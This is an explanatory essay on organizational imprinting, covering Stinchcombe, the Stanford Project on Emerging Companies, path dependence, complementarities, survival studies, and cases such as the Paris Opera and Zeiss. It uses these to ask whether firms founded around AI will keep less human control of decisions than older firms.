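# Organizational imprinting and the persistence of founding employment blueprints

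## What organizational imprinting is

Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) reported in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* that young technology firms in Silicon Valley that dropped their founder's model of employment later failed at about three times the rate of firms that kept it. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) reported in *Labor Pains* that employees also left such firms faster, and that most of the extra departures seemed to come from the most senior staff.

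Both papers come from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies (SPEC), a study begun in 1994 of some 170 young firms, and both test organizational imprinting, the idea that a firm takes on features of the circumstances in which it begins and keeps them after those circumstances change. Researchers use the term "founding conditions" for these circumstances, which are the technology, labour market, law, finance, ideas and people on hand when someone sets the firm up. If imprinting is strong, a firm's founding date helps predict how the firm works decades later, and whether it began before or after capable AI would matter a good deal.

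### Stinchcombe's observation

The American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe brought the idea into organization theory in 1965, in a handbook chapter called "Social Structure and Organizations". He had noticed that organizations founded in the same period tend to resemble each other and to differ from those founded in other periods, and that these differences persist long afterwards, even when the organizations all face the same conditions. In construction, one of his examples, builders in European cities already used specialised craftsmen, subcontractors for each craft and a new contract with each customer before the industrial revolution. The trade still worked that way in the 1960s, long after the factory had become the normal way to organize manual labour.

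Stinchcombe's explanation starts with the resources available to founders. A podcast guide to the chapter, Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations*, lists the economic and technical conditions of the time, the elites who control the resources a new organization needs, and its ties to the labour market. Business schools did not exist in 1750, so master builders did not design firms that needed their graduates.

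None of this determines exactly what founders build, since those starting in the same year still build different organizations. It also explains only why cohorts (all the firms founded in the same period) differ at founding. Explaining why the differences last requires a further argument. Stinchcombe offered several, including that the old form may still work well enough.

### A definition in three parts

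Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik (2013), in a literature review called *Imprinting*, gave the idea a tighter definition with three parts. First, a firm goes through a sensitive period, short compared with its life, when it is unusually open to outside influence. Second, during that period it develops features that reflect prominent features of its environment. Third, those features persist after the environment has changed significantly. Founding is the obvious sensitive period, but the definition allows for others. It also covers people. Someone who picks up habits in an early job and carries them to later ones has a career imprint.

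Alder Credit, a hypothetical lender to small businesses, opens in 1994. Loan files are on paper, credit reports arrive by fax, and bankers consider a second reviewer ordinary prudence, so the founders require two loan officers to read and sign every loan. By 2026, software scores applications in seconds, newer lenders collect no signatures, and no law requires them. Alder still requires two signatures, which would count as imprinting.

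Small changes to the story would make it a poor example of imprinting. If a regulator still required two signatures, the rule's survival would not be evidence of imprinting, because the relevant part of the environment would not have changed. If Alder's managers had introduced the rule after a fraud in 2009, it would not be a founding imprint, though one could argue that the crisis opened a second sensitive period. If the founder had insisted on two signatures because of a superstition that nobody else in lending shared, the rule would have persisted but would not reflect the environment of 1994. If Alder had dropped the second signature in the year the software arrived, the founding environment would have shaped the rule, but the imprint would not have persisted.

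The superstition case is less clear-cut than it looks, since founders get their ideas from somewhere, and this affects how to read SPEC. The researchers deliberately chose firms from one region and one broad sector, so that all of them would face much the same labour market and law. Organizational theory predicts a single dominant employment model in such a setting, as Burton (2001) points out in *The Company They Keep*, but the founders described several. Those differences must have come largely from something other than the shared setting. So the tripled failure rate is evidence about the risk of leaving a founding model. Testing Stinchcombe's original point, that firms founded in different periods differ, requires data that span a longer period than SPEC's.

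Firms can still change their founding blueprint, and nearly half of the SPEC firms had done so by the time the researchers interviewed their chief executives. An imprint can also continue after the founders leave. In *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips studied a social venture whose entrepreneurs left soon after founding it, and traced how the founders' imprint developed among the people who remained.

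### Inertia, path dependence and age

Structural inertia is the tendency of an organization's basic features to change more slowly than its environment. Michael Hannan and John Freeman set out the theory in 1984. In their example, which Hannan and colleagues repeat, a university changes its textbooks constantly but would find it extraordinarily difficult to replace a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training. A feature is inert if it is hard to change, wherever it came from. If Alder had adopted a signature rule in 2009 and could never get rid of it, the rule would be inert but would not be a founding imprint.

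In path dependence, early steps make a course of action increasingly hard to reverse. The process can start at any time, and it can start by accident. If Alder buys loan software with two approval fields, trains its officers in pairs and writes its audit manual around the pairs, each step makes its two-approval rule harder to drop. Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996), in *The Road Taken*, describe similar dependencies among personnel practices. A start-up that plans to train its workers heavily gains more than other firms do from screening applicants carefully and keeping turnover low, and once all of these practices are in place, removing one is awkward. Many imprints may well survive through path dependence, but path dependence can also occur without an imprint.

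Age effects are the hardest of the three to separate from imprinting in data. Firms may grow more formal as they age, whatever decade they began in. In any single year, a firm's age is that year minus its founding year, so researchers surveying firms in 2026 might find that thirty-year-old firms review more decisions than two-year-old firms but be unable to tell whether the cause is being thirty or having started in 1996. Comparing firms of the same age helps, such as lenders that were five years old in 1999 and lenders that are five years old in 2026. But then the calendar year differs too, as does whatever else changed in between, and no single comparison can separate all these effects. In SPEC, letting the failure rate vary with age did not significantly improve the models of Hannan and colleagues. That is mildly reassuring, though the firms studied were no more than about ten years old,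 a narrow range in which to look for an effect of age.

### Blueprints, and two meanings of control

SPEC measured the employment blueprint, meaning a founder's premises about what ties employees to the firm, how to select them, and how to coordinate and control their work. A company of twelve people has few personnel policies to compare, and Baron and colleagues suggest that very young firms may differ less in their practices than in what their founders take for granted. One founder they interviewed summed up the model as "you work, you get paid", while another wanted the firm to stay like a family.

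"Control" in that definition means control of employees. The options Burton found in the interviews were pressure from peers and company culture, professional norms, formal procedures, and direct oversight by the boss. The question about AI instead concerns human control, which is a person's authority and practical ability to approve, alter or stop a decision. A firm with any of the SPEC blueprints could let software set its prices, or refuse to. SPEC can therefore inform the AI question only by analogy, as a case of firms changing something basic about how they run.

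The definition of human control needs to include both authority and practical ability. Suppose Alder still requires two signatures, but its software now sends the same two officers 600 loans a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, they have 48 seconds for each loan. They have the authority to refuse any loan, but almost no practical ability to find the ones they ought to refuse. The 1994 rule would be unchanged, but most of the human control it once gave would be gone. A researcher who looked only at the rulebook would miss this loss and conclude that the founding practice had fully persisted.

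Headcount is also a poor guide to human control. If a five-person firm's AI system drafts 100 customer refunds a day, the staff can review them all within an hour by taking twenty each and spending three minutes on each one. A retailer with 5,000 employees, most of them in shops and warehouses, might use software that resets two million prices a night, with the changes taking effect at once and no way for staff to review them or hold one back. Evidence that AI start-ups employ few people therefore does not by itself show that they run without human control.

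### The question about AI as four claims

An AI-native firm is built around AI capabilities from its founding. Studies define the term differently, so a finding about AI-native firms is clear only if the definition used is clear. A legacy firm was founded before the technology in question was available.

A population of firms can lose human control through conversion or cohort replacement. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 lenders, 900 are legacy firms where a person reviews each loan and 100 are AI-native firms where nobody does. Ten years later, only 500 of the 1,000 lenders have a person reviewing loans. If 400 legacy firms dropped the review, the change is conversion, meaning that existing firms moved from their founding model to another. If 400 legacy firms closed and 400 new lenders without review replaced them, it is cohort replacement, meaning change that comes from the entry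 and growth of new firms and the decline of old ones. The totals are the same in both cases, so researchers have to follow individual firms to tell which happened.

The imprinting story about AI is a story of cohort replacement. It says that human control will decline because new firms begin without it while old firms hold on to it and lose ground. Put that way, it is a chain of four claims:

1. AI-native firms start with less human control of decisions than older firms have.
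2. They keep it that way as they grow and as their circumstances change.
3. Older firms keep more human control, even when AI could take the decisions.
4. The new firms displace the old ones.

Each claim could fail on its own. AI-native founders might review everything, as the five people with their refunds do. They might start without review and then add it when a large customer or an insurer insists. Older firms might convert. The new firms might also stay small or fail. Stinchcombe's chapter is also the source of the phrase "liability of newness", which describes the tendency of new kinds of organization to fail before they have worked out how to operate. Four claims that are each fairly likely can be unlikely to all hold. For example, if each has a 70% chance of holding given that the ones before it do, the chance that all four hold is about 24%.

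SPEC's evidence on whether firms keep what they start with is less clear than it first appears. The tripled failure rate shows that changing the founding model was dangerous, but a great many firms changed it anyway. The sample consisted of young firms, which Hannan and colleagues thought might make their test conservative, because an organization's identity probably hardens with age. If they are right, a bank founded in 1920 should find conversion harder than a software company founded in 1990 did. But a bank that faces ruin unless it converts may still take the risk.

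If older firms do not keep human control, the imprinting account is wrong, but that would also be no comfort to people who want human control to last. Human control would disappear sooner, because its loss would not depend on new firms growing.

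## Theory: why founding structures last and how they fade

The word "imprinting" comes from research on animals. In 1873 the British amateur biologist Douglas Spalding reported that domestic birds follow the first moving object they see, and in the 1930s the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz named the behaviour. According to *Imprinting in Family Firms*, a short survey of research on family businesses, Lorenz insisted that imprinting differed from other learning because the bird could form the attachment only during a brief period early in life and kept it even after meeting other moving objects.

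Firms have no instinct that holds them to their early habits. Their staff leave, their managers watch competitors, and their owners can vote to change almost anything. If Alder Credit, the hypothetical lender from 1994, still has two officers sign every loan in 2026, something must be keeping the practice in place. Theorists have proposed several explanations, and each implies that a different kind of pressure would end the practice.

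### Stinchcombe's three reasons

Stinchcombe thought a founding structure might last because it still works as well as the alternatives, because interests and traditions protect it, or because competition is too weak to remove it.

Alder's second-signature rule could survive for any of these reasons. The second officer may still catch enough bad loans to justify the salary. The officers may sit on the committee that would have to abolish the rule and sincerely believe that careful lenders work in pairs. Or Alder may be the only lender in three counties that understands farm equipment, so it can stay in business despite wasting some of its officers' time.

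If Alder keeps its second-signature rule because it works, the firm will drop it soon after it stops working. If the rule survives because the officers protect it, it will last as long as they have the votes. Weak competition is a problem for the imprinting argument about AI, which depends on older firms keeping human control and newer firms displacing them. Rivals too weak to force Alder to drop the rule are probably also too weak to take most of its customers. Old habits may therefore last longest in markets where newer firms are slowest to replace older ones.

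### Staff who fit, and promises made to them

A firm can also keep its founding model because of who joins and who leaves. Baron and colleagues expected that first leaders who stayed in charge longer would have more time to screen out employees who did not suit their model, and that the effect would continue after those leaders left.

The process can be strong even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 60 of Alder's 100 employees like the two-signature rule and 40 dislike it. Each year 5% of the first group and 20% of the second leave, and because applicants know Alder's reputation, 80% of new hires like the rule. After ten years about 89 of the 100 employees would like it. (These numbers are invented, but the direction does not depend on them much. If only 60% of new hires liked the rule, its supporters would still end up as about 86% of the staff.)

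Reputation can also cause trouble for a firm that changes its employment model. Baron and colleagues point out that the labour market takes time to notice the change, so the firm may keep attracting people who wanted the old model and may soon leave. In SPEC, though, the extra departures seemed to come mostly from senior staff, which fits the implicit contract mechanism better.

An implicit contract is an unwritten understanding about what employees owe the firm and what it owes them. A founder's former colleague may join an eight-person start-up on the understanding that she will run her own projects, and she will remember this even if no one wrote it down. A new employment model can break that understanding and, at the same time, make her skills obsolete and lower her standing in the firm. Baron and colleagues give the example of American health care organizations that began to evaluate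 and reward physicians by the number of patients they saw. The change conflicted with what most physicians believed their job was and led to rancour and attempts to unionize.

This mechanism protects human review only where staff expected review to be part of their job when they took it. Loan officers who took the job to exercise judgment might fight to keep reviewing loans, while a clerk who spends the day approving refunds might be delighted to stop.

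### Practices that only work together

Practices are complementary when doing more of one raises the return from doing more of the other. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of the empirical work on such practices, notes that they can make an organization harder to change when its parts are tightly coupled.

Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, built a model of the firm around this idea to explain why manufacturers were moving from mass production to flexible production of many products. Textbook methods for finding a firm's best choice usually assume that profit changes smoothly and has a single peak. Their method requires neither assumption, so it can be applied to a firm choosing between two whole ways of working, where profit may have two peaks with a dip between them.

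An invented example shows the dip. Alder has to decide how to review loans and whom to employ. The table gives its yearly profit, in units of $100,000, for each combination.

| | Experienced loan officers | Analysts who test software |
|---|---|---|
| Two people read every loan | 10 | 5 |
| Software decides and staff check a sample | 5 | 12 |

In 1994 the bottom right combination earned less than 10 because the software was poor, but now it earns 12. Alder starts at the top left. If it installs the software but keeps its loan officers, it has expensive experts with little to do and nobody who can tell when the software is wrong, so its profit falls to 5. If it hires the analysts first, they have no software to test and are bad at reading loan files, so profit also falls to 5. The practices are complementary because changing the review method lowers Alder's annual profit by 5 if it keeps the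 old staff but raises it by 7 if it already has the new staff.

Suppose Alder changes its review method in the first year and its staff at the start of the second. Over three years it earns 5 + 12 + 12 = 29, whereas it would have earned 30 by doing nothing. Only in the fourth year does the change pull ahead. A founder who opens a lender today and picks the new pair from the start earns 36 over the same three years, because she has no old pair to leave. (She could also pick a mismatched pair and earn 15. Being new helps only if she knows which practices go together.)

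The dip is worse when different people control the two practices. Alder's head of credit, deciding alone, sees that new software would halve profits, and the head of personnel sees the same about new staff. Neither moves, though both would prefer 12. *The Matrix of Change*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, concludes from Milgrom and Roberts's theory that interactions between practices can make it impossible to introduce a complex new system in a fully decentralized way, so managers have to plan the change as a whole. A large survey of European firms covering 1992 to 1996 offers some support. *Change and Complementarities in the New Competitive Landscape*, which drew on the survey, found widespread but not revolutionary change in how the firms organized themselves, and suggests that the benefits of new practices depended on which ones firms adopted together.

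However, complementarity explains why firms delay change better than it explains why they never change. An extra 2 a year for ever, starting next year, is worth 20 today at an interest rate of 10%. That is four times the loss of 5, so a patient owner should accept the bad year. If Alder still doesn't change, there must be another reason. Its owners might be impatient, its bank might stop lending to it after one bad year, or its managers might doubt that the 12 is achievable.

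Disruption can add to the loss, and a firm can fail while changing to a model that would have suited it better. Baron and colleagues use Barnett and Carroll's distinction between the process effects of a change, which are the disruption from making it, and its content effects, which are the gain or loss from having the new arrangement instead of the old. In the example, the content effect is the rise from 10 to 12. The year at 5 is a process effect, as is anything Alder loses when angry officers resign.

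### Fading, strengthening and overwriting

None of these mechanisms guarantees that an imprint stays the same. Simsek, Fox and Heavey (2015), in *What's Past Is Prologue*, reviewed 119 studies of imprinting and proposed a framework that separates how an imprint forms, what happens to it afterwards, and how it affects the firm's behaviour and results. An imprint can persist, strengthen, decay or give way to a new one. If Alder's imprint strengthened, the firm might begin to require two signatures for hiring and travel expenses too. If it decayed, the firm might require two signatures only for loans above $50,000, and later only for loans above $500,000.

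*Imprinting in Family Firms* describes a case of overwriting at one of Ireland's leading tea companies, where a crisis long after the founding weakened an old imprint and left a new one. The family had been prominent in public life for three generations. In 1979, after the chief executive took part in passing a controversial bill, people spread false claims that the tea was poisonous, and the family received death threats. The family withdrew from public view, and later generations kept putting privacy first.

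Managers can also rework an imprint deliberately. The same survey describes research on the Gallagher Group, a New Zealand company, in which Sinha and colleagues found that leaders repeated the parts of the company's inherited strategy that suited current conditions and suspended the rest. It also describes a study by Pieper and colleagues, which found that simple rules, such as hiring relatives only on merit, helped imprints last across generations better than elaborate strategies did. A rule as simple as "A person approves every loan" might therefore last well.

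It is less certain that the rule would keep serving its original purpose. In the social venture that De Cuyper and colleagues studied, the first imprint persisted, but its form and function changed over time. Alder's signatures could likewise begin as a check on bad loans and end as paperwork kept for auditors.

The tea company also illustrates the claim that firms have sensitive periods after founding. Marquis (2019) gives going public and changing the main business as typical examples in *Theorizing Historical Processes*. *History matters for organizations* generalizes the idea by dividing a firm's past into short junctures, when it develops structures and routines with a lasting influence, and longer, calmer periods, when that influence grows, holds or weakens.

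Imprints may plausibly last, grow, fade or be replaced, and new sensitive periods may open at any time, but this makes the theory harder to test because almost any history will fit. Researchers can attribute a founding practice that survives to imprinting and one that disappears to a later sensitive period. The theory rules out an outcome only if researchers say in advance which events count as sensitive periods and which features should last. This is a serious gap for AI. If adopting AI amounts to changing the main business, older firms may become easiest to reshape just when the technology arrives, and the theory would predict conversion rather than persistence.

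### What it would take to prove an imprint

A researcher who wants to test for an imprint on loan review might start with a simple regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome:

*Share of loans a person reviews today = a + b × founding conditions + c × current conditions + error*

Founding conditions could be a variable equal to 1 if the lender opened before good scoring software existed, and 0 otherwise. Current conditions would include today's regulations, loan sizes and software prices. Imprinting theory predicts that b is above zero. If b is 30, the share of loans reviewed is 30 percentage points higher at a lender founded before the software than at a newer lender facing the same conditions today. The researcher could test whether the imprint fades by letting b vary with the firm's age.

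SPEC offers a rough version of this comparison. The founder's original blueprint predicted how heavily a firm relied on managers and administrators at the time of the study, but the current chief executive's blueprint did not. This result is expected under imprinting, though Baron and colleagues had to rely on founders' memories, and a chief executive's beliefs are only one part of a firm's current conditions.

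**Age, period and cohort.** Often the only founding condition in the data is the year of founding. In that case, no amount of data can separate b from the effects of age and calendar year, because any two of founding year, age and calendar year determine the third. Suppose that in 2000 all lenders review every loan, and that the share reviewed then falls by one percentage point a year at every lender, old or new. A lender founded in 2000 reviews 90% of its loans in 2010, and so does a lender founded in 2010. Now suppose instead that calendar year has no effect, but each lender's share falls by one point with every year of age, and each year's new lenders start one point lower than the previous year's. By 2010 the first lender has lost ten points through age, and the second has just started ten points lower, so both again review 90%. The two accounts also give the same figures for every other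 lender in every other year, so the data cannot distinguish the first account, which has no imprint, from the second, which has a large one.

The researcher needs further assumptions or data to separate the effects of founding conditions from those of age and calendar year. She could assume that age has no effect, but her answer would then depend on that assumption being right. She could look for a sharp difference between lenders founded just before the software arrived and those founded just after, which steady trends would not easily explain. The best option is to measure founding conditions directly and compare lenders founded in the same year in places where those conditions differed, such as two regions that got the software five years apart. These lenders would be the same age in any given year but would have started under different conditions.

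Surveys of old firms can misstate how often founding practices last, because they include only firms that still exist. Suppose 100 lenders open in 1994 with a rule requiring a second signature, and half of them drop it by 2010. If 60% of the lenders that dropped the rule then fail, but only 20% of those that kept it do, 20 lenders without the rule and 40 with it survive. A researcher surveying them in 2026 would find that two thirds had kept the rule, although only half of the original 100 did. If keeping the rule had made failure more likely than dropping it, the survey would instead understate how many lenders kept it.

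SPEC is also open to survivorship bias. The researchers wrote to 250 firms from their 1994 list, and some had already closed, moved away or been bought. Firms that changed their blueprint and collapsed before the researchers reached them are missing from the data. Hannan and colleagues found that firms that changed their blueprint were more likely to fail, so such changes may have been more common than the sample suggests.

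Founders choose some of the conditions they start in, so those conditions are not randomly assigned. A founder who distrusts automated decisions might open a lender in a region where good software is not yet available, partly because she does not mind going without it, and still make people read every loan thirty years later. A regression would attribute the reading to the region, but her caution explains both the location and the reading. If founders of lenders that start without the software are on average half a point more cautious on some scale, and each point of caution raises the share of loans that people review by 40 percentage points, the estimate of b will be 20 percentage points too high, even if founding conditions have no effect.

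The same difficulty affects attempts to show that practices are complementary. Well-run firms may hire carefully, train heavily and make more money simply because they are well run. *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* shows that when firms choose practices for reasons a researcher cannot observe, several procedures may all be biased in much the same way, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper proposes modelling the choice of practices and their effect on productivity together, which requires observing outside factors that influence those choices.

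### The adaptationist objection

In *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory*, Astley and Van de Ven (1983) listed among the field's basic disputes whether environmental constraints or managers' choices determine what organizations do. Adaptationists emphasize managers' choices. They argue that managers change a firm when doing so benefits it, and that owners replace managers who don't. They would explain a feature that has lasted thirty years by saying that it was worth keeping at each annual budget.

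Stinchcombe concedes much of this, since his first reason is that the structure still works. Suppose Alder's second signature costs $40 of an officer's time per loan and stops one bad loan in every thousand. If a bad loan costs $60,000, the signature saves $60 per loan, which is more than it costs. A researcher who cannot see the losses it prevents will compare Alder with a newer lender that makes simpler loans, find that Alder reviews more, and attribute the difference to 1994.

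Adaptationists can accept the dip in the complementarity example too. If Alder would lose more in the bad year than it could ever recover, staying at 10 is the right decision, and an outsider who calls it inertia overlooks the loss from changing. Adaptationists could also answer the SPEC result about managers and administrators. A founder picks a line of business along with a blueprint, and some lines of business may need more administrators both at founding and later.

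This last argument makes the adaptationist view untestable if it counts every obstacle to change as a cost and assumes that every firm that stays the same found change too expensive. It also leaves founding conditions with a good deal of influence. Change is expensive for Alder because of its officers, files and reputation, which all date from the 1990s. A new lender with the same customers would not face that cost.

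The two views make different predictions when the payoff from change far exceeds any reasonable cost of making it. Suppose that better software raises the new pair's profit from 12 to 30. Adaptationists would expect Alder to convert within a few years, so its founding date would soon be little help in predicting how it makes loans. If the imprint is strong, Alder will keep requiring two signatures while newer lenders take its customers.

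## Historical and archival studies of founding cohorts

SPEC covered only young firms. To learn whether a founding feature can last a century or survive a war, researchers need records kept for other purposes, such as royal decrees, company correspondence and government surveys of employers.

### The Paris Opera

On 28 June 1669, Louis XIV gave Pierre Perrin, who had written works for the royal chapel, permission to found an academy of opera. According to the privilege, which the Paris Opera has published in translation, Perrin took his ideas from Italy, where academies performed operas, and from the cities and courts in Germany and England that had copied them. The people who paid for these performances recovered their money from the public at the door. Perrin proposed to do the same in French verse. According to the Paris Opera's history, he also received a twelve-year monopoly on such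 performances everywhere in the kingdom except at court.

When Perrin founded the Paris Opera in 1669, he combined academies, ticket sales and Italian opera, all of which were already known in the city. He could instead have opened an ordinary theatre or written only for the court. Johnson (2007), in *What is organizational imprinting?*, uses the case to argue that entrepreneurs select elements of their period and build them into an organization, where they may remain for decades or even centuries. The imprint is therefore partly chosen. But Perrin also needed the king's signature, which was presumably easier to get for an academy that would bring credit to the kingdom than for a playhouse.

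Perrin was in prison for debt when his first opera, *Pomone*, opened in 1671. A year later the composer Jean-Baptiste Lully bought the privilege from him and renamed the company the Royal Academy of Music. The arrangement survived Perrin's departure, so a long-serving founder cannot be the reason it lasted.

Brian Vick's (2009) review of Johnson's *Backstage at the Revolution* describes how, after 1789, the revolutionaries took away the Opera's monopoly and moved it back and forth between municipal and private control. They also gave it special subsidies and kept its lavish staging, while they destroyed most other symbols of royal luxury. *Backstage at the Revolution* traces this treatment to the Opera's founding as both a public theatre and a royal academy, a dual role it had always kept, which let some revolutionaries see it as a French achievement worth keeping.

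Vick wonders whether a simpler explanation might also help. Institutions of royal glory could easily become institutions of national glory, as the Louvre did. The Louvre had never been a public theatre, so Perrin's particular combination may not have been necessary. The Opera's luxury may also have simply remained effective, since it drew wealthy audiences from France and abroad, which would be the first of Stinchcombe's three reasons. We cannot tell from a single organization which explanation is right, but the case does show that a founding design can outlast both its founder and the regime that approved it, though the monopoly, which was part of the design, did not last.

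### The two Zeiss companies

Carl Zeiss opened his optical workshop in Jena in 1846. Microscope makers at the time designed lenses by trial and error. Zeiss disliked this, and in 1850 he asked a mathematician to find a better method. The mathematician died in 1854 without finding one. Zeiss tried again in 1865 with a physicist, Ernst Abbe, and by 1872 Abbe had a theory that let him calculate a lens before anyone ground it.

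The firm had fewer than 40 employees in 1872 and more than 350 by 1889. As it grew, Abbe handed calculation, technical drawing and measurement to specialists, and later managers kept dividing the work the same way. His own job covered research, manufacturing and business, and his successors had similarly broad jobs.

The end of the Second World War split Zeiss in two. American troops reached Jena first, and when they had to leave it to the Soviet army, they took 77 of the firm's most important staff with them. These people started a second Zeiss company from scratch at Oberkochen, in West Germany. The firm's patent documents and technical drawings had disappeared. Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander (2000) treated the division as a natural experiment, in which outside events put similar subjects in different conditions. They and other researchers have noted that the West German company recreated parts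 of the pre-war organization. Its department heads were again responsible for a product from research through to sales. In Jena, a 1945 plan likewise put the head of the development offices in charge of the whole subject.

The people probably carried the structure with them, since they remained after the drawings were gone. This doesn't show that the drawings would have failed without the people, because neither company had only the drawings. The 77 also had their own reasons to rebuild an organization that gave scientists a lot of authority, and such an organization may simply be a good way to make microscopes. A useful comparison would be an optical company started in 1945 by people who had never worked at Zeiss. If it had adopted the same structure, the product would explain that structure better than the founders' history at Zeiss does.

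The dates fit poorly with a strict version of imprinting. Zeiss wanted a scientific method almost from the start, but the specialist jobs appeared only after 1872, when the firm was 26 years old. Someone looking for the origin of these jobs in the conditions of 1846 would find a craft workshop where each worker built a complete instrument. Marquis and Tilcsik's definition can accommodate this if the move to calculated lenses counts as a second sensitive period.

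### Company boards before and after air travel

The technology of a founding period can also have a lasting effect on a whole city. Marquis (2003) studied ties between companies in American cities that were formed by shared directors, people who sat on the boards of two companies at once. The study found that companies in cities that grew up before air travel still tended to have more of these ties to other local companies than those in cities that grew up after it.

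Before air travel, a director who lived across the country might have spent days on a train to attend one meeting, so companies had a good reason to choose directors who lived nearby. That reason became much weaker once people could fly. In cities where large companies appeared only later, those companies could recruit directors from all over the country from the beginning. But companies in the older cities could fly directors in too, so it is not obvious why any difference between older and newer cities should remain.

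One possible answer is that boards choose people they know. Suppose two companies each have ten directors, with six local directors at the company in an old city and two at the company in a new city. Each year one director, picked at random, retires, and the others choose a replacement from their acquaintances, who are local in the same proportion as the board. After forty years, nearly all the original directors will have left, but the boards will still have six and two local directors on average. If each board instead filled one vacancy in ten through a national search in which 20% of those chosen were local, the average gap would shrink from 4 directors to about 2.7 over the same period.

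A company founded in the old city in 1990 would probably recruit its first directors from the same circle and so take on habits from the railway age. This makes it harder to predict how a firm works from its founding date, since a new firm can copy the older firms around it. An AI-native lender that hires its head of credit from Alder might likewise copy Alder's loan reviews.

Marquis, in *The Dynamics of Organizational Imprinting*, applies similar reasoning to American banks. He separates the resources a bank had at founding from the capabilities its early environment led it to develop, and suggests that banks founded where conditions encouraged their units to coordinate should later have been more likely to grow by acquisition. Without this distinction, a bank that buys others decades later because it has always been rich could be mistaken for one that does so because of capabilities it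 developed early on.

*Not All Bridging Ties Are Equal*, a study of Nashville's legal industry from 1933 to 1978, contrasts three ways that ties bridging separate groups might affect a firm over time. If the benefits of a tie decay quickly, a firm's recent ties should matter most. If the benefits accumulate as the firm learns from one tie after another, its whole history of ties should matter. If ties leave an imprint, the period in which the firm formed them should matter even much later.

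### How long founding conditions affect survival

Geroski, Mata and Portugal (2007), in *Founding Conditions and the Survival of New Firms*, estimated how quickly founding effects fade, which none of these cases shows. They used an annual survey that covers every firm in Portugal with paid employees, and followed 118,114 firms that started between 1983 and 1993. They excluded firms founded in 1990 because that year's survey lacked workforce data. They counted a firm as closed if it was missing from the survey for at least two years in a row. Of the 7,829 firms founded in 1983, 75% were still active after one year and 30% after ten.

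The researchers measured five conditions, both at founding and in each later year. These were the number of employees, the share of employees with a degree, the growth of the economy, the share of firms in the industry that were new, and the industry's concentration (how far a few large firms dominated it). Their preferred equation is

*log of exit rate at age t = baseline for age t + β × change since founding + σ × φ^(t−1) × founding value*

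The exit rate is the hazard of closing. φ determines how quickly the weight on the founding value fades. If φ is 1, the weight stays constant, and if φ is 0.9, it falls by 10% each year.

| Condition at founding | φ | Weight falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| Number of employees | 0.965 | before year 21 |
| Share with a degree | 0.922 | before year 10 |
| Economic growth | 0.950 | before year 15 |
| Share of firms that were new | 1.015 | no fading found |
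| Concentration | 0.006 | before year 2 |

No firm in the data was much more than ten years old, so the figures of 15 and 21 years are extrapolations. Geroski and colleagues acknowledge that "permanent" in their results means less than "forever".

They also compared the combined effect of all five conditions by setting each at a favourable or unfavourable level. Founding conditions mattered most in the first years. Between the eighth and tenth years, unfavourable founding conditions still raised the yearly exit rate by 5 percentage points compared with favourable ones, while unfavourable current conditions raised it by 6 points.

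The half-lives in the table are easy to misread, though, because the equation compares firms whose conditions have changed by the same amount since founding. If nothing has changed since, a firm that started when the economy was growing at 5% and one that started when it was growing at 1% also differ in their current conditions. To find the founding year's own contribution, one has to subtract β, the effect of current conditions.

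For economic growth, in the version of the model without fading, this leaves an effect of about 2%. Each extra percentage point of growth in the founding year lowered a firm's later exit rate by about 2%, with current growth held equal, while an extra point of growth in the current year lowered it by about 2.6%. A firm that would otherwise have had a 10% chance of closing this year would have a 9.2% chance if the economy had grown at 5% instead of 1% when it opened. In the version with fading, less than a third of the separate founding effect is left by the tenth year, although the table suggests that it takes almost fifteen years to lose half. (The estimate of φ for growth is only barely distinguishable from 1, so the true fading could be slower.)

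Firms that started with more employees survived longer, but among firms with the same number of employees today, those that started larger were more likely to close. This makes sense because, of two firms that now have ten employees, one that began with thirty has shrunk, while one that began with three has grown. Mata, Portugal and Guimaraes, in *The Survival of New Plants*, similarly found that current size predicted failure better than initial size, and that past growth mattered after they accounted for size. Starting large seems to help mainly because firms that start large tend to stay fairly large.

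The result for graduates looks much more like an imprint. When the share of graduates among a firm's first employees was 10 percentage points higher, its exit rate was about 5% lower, with the current share held equal. Later changes in the share made almost no difference to exit, even though firms changed it a great deal. Geroski and colleagues suggest that the first employees shape rules and routines that last after they leave.

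The findings may have more mundane explanations. Founders who hire graduates may be better at running firms for other reasons. The average firm in the data had between four and five employees, so one graduate leaving could change the graduate share by 20 percentage points or more, and such a noisy measure can make later changes look unimportant. Firms in trouble may also be more likely to replace their staff. Geroski and colleagues cite William Boeker's 1989 work on the founding strategies of semiconductor firms, among other research, for the point that firms are more likely to change after performing badly.

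### Firms born in crowded markets

The lasting effect of new competitors fits what Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan called density delay. They argued in 1989 that firms founded in crowded markets keep a higher death rate for years afterwards. Geroski and colleagues describe two reasons for this. Firms that start when money and skilled people are scarce may never build a good organization. Crowding may also push them into poor parts of the market, where they become so specialized that they can't move when better ones open up.

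Anand Swaminathan made the opposite argument, called "trial by fire," in 1996. If the weakest firms fail within a year or so of a harsh start, the survivors should be stronger than average and less likely to fail later. Suppose 100 firms open in a crowded market, half of them weak, and 40 of the weak ones close in the first year. Of the 60 left, 50 are strong. In an easier market where only 10 of the weak firms close, 50 of the 90 left are strong. The first group could have the lower failure rate from the second year on, even if crowding somewhat damaged every firm in it.

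The Portuguese data give some support to each side. When new firms made up 28% of an industry instead of 18%, firms founded that year had an exit rate about 5% or 6% higher throughout the observed period, holding current entry constant. Current entry had a smaller effect that was not clearly different from zero. Founding in a concentrated industry lowered the exit rate at first, but the benefit disappeared almost immediately, which Geroski and colleagues read as support for trial by fire.

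If many AI-native firms enter the same market within a few years, density delay predicts that they will fail at unusually high rates for a long time. That would slow cohort replacement, but an effect of 5% or 6% on the exit rate is too small to stop it.

### Intentions and transmission

Archives show founding effects lasting many years in settings as different as a theatre, a microscope maker and small Portuguese firms. They seldom show what a founder intended or how a feature passed from one group of employees to the next. Zeiss is unusual because its surviving papers and employees' recollections describe Carl Zeiss inspecting instruments on the shop floor and Abbe making sure that craftsmen followed his calculations.

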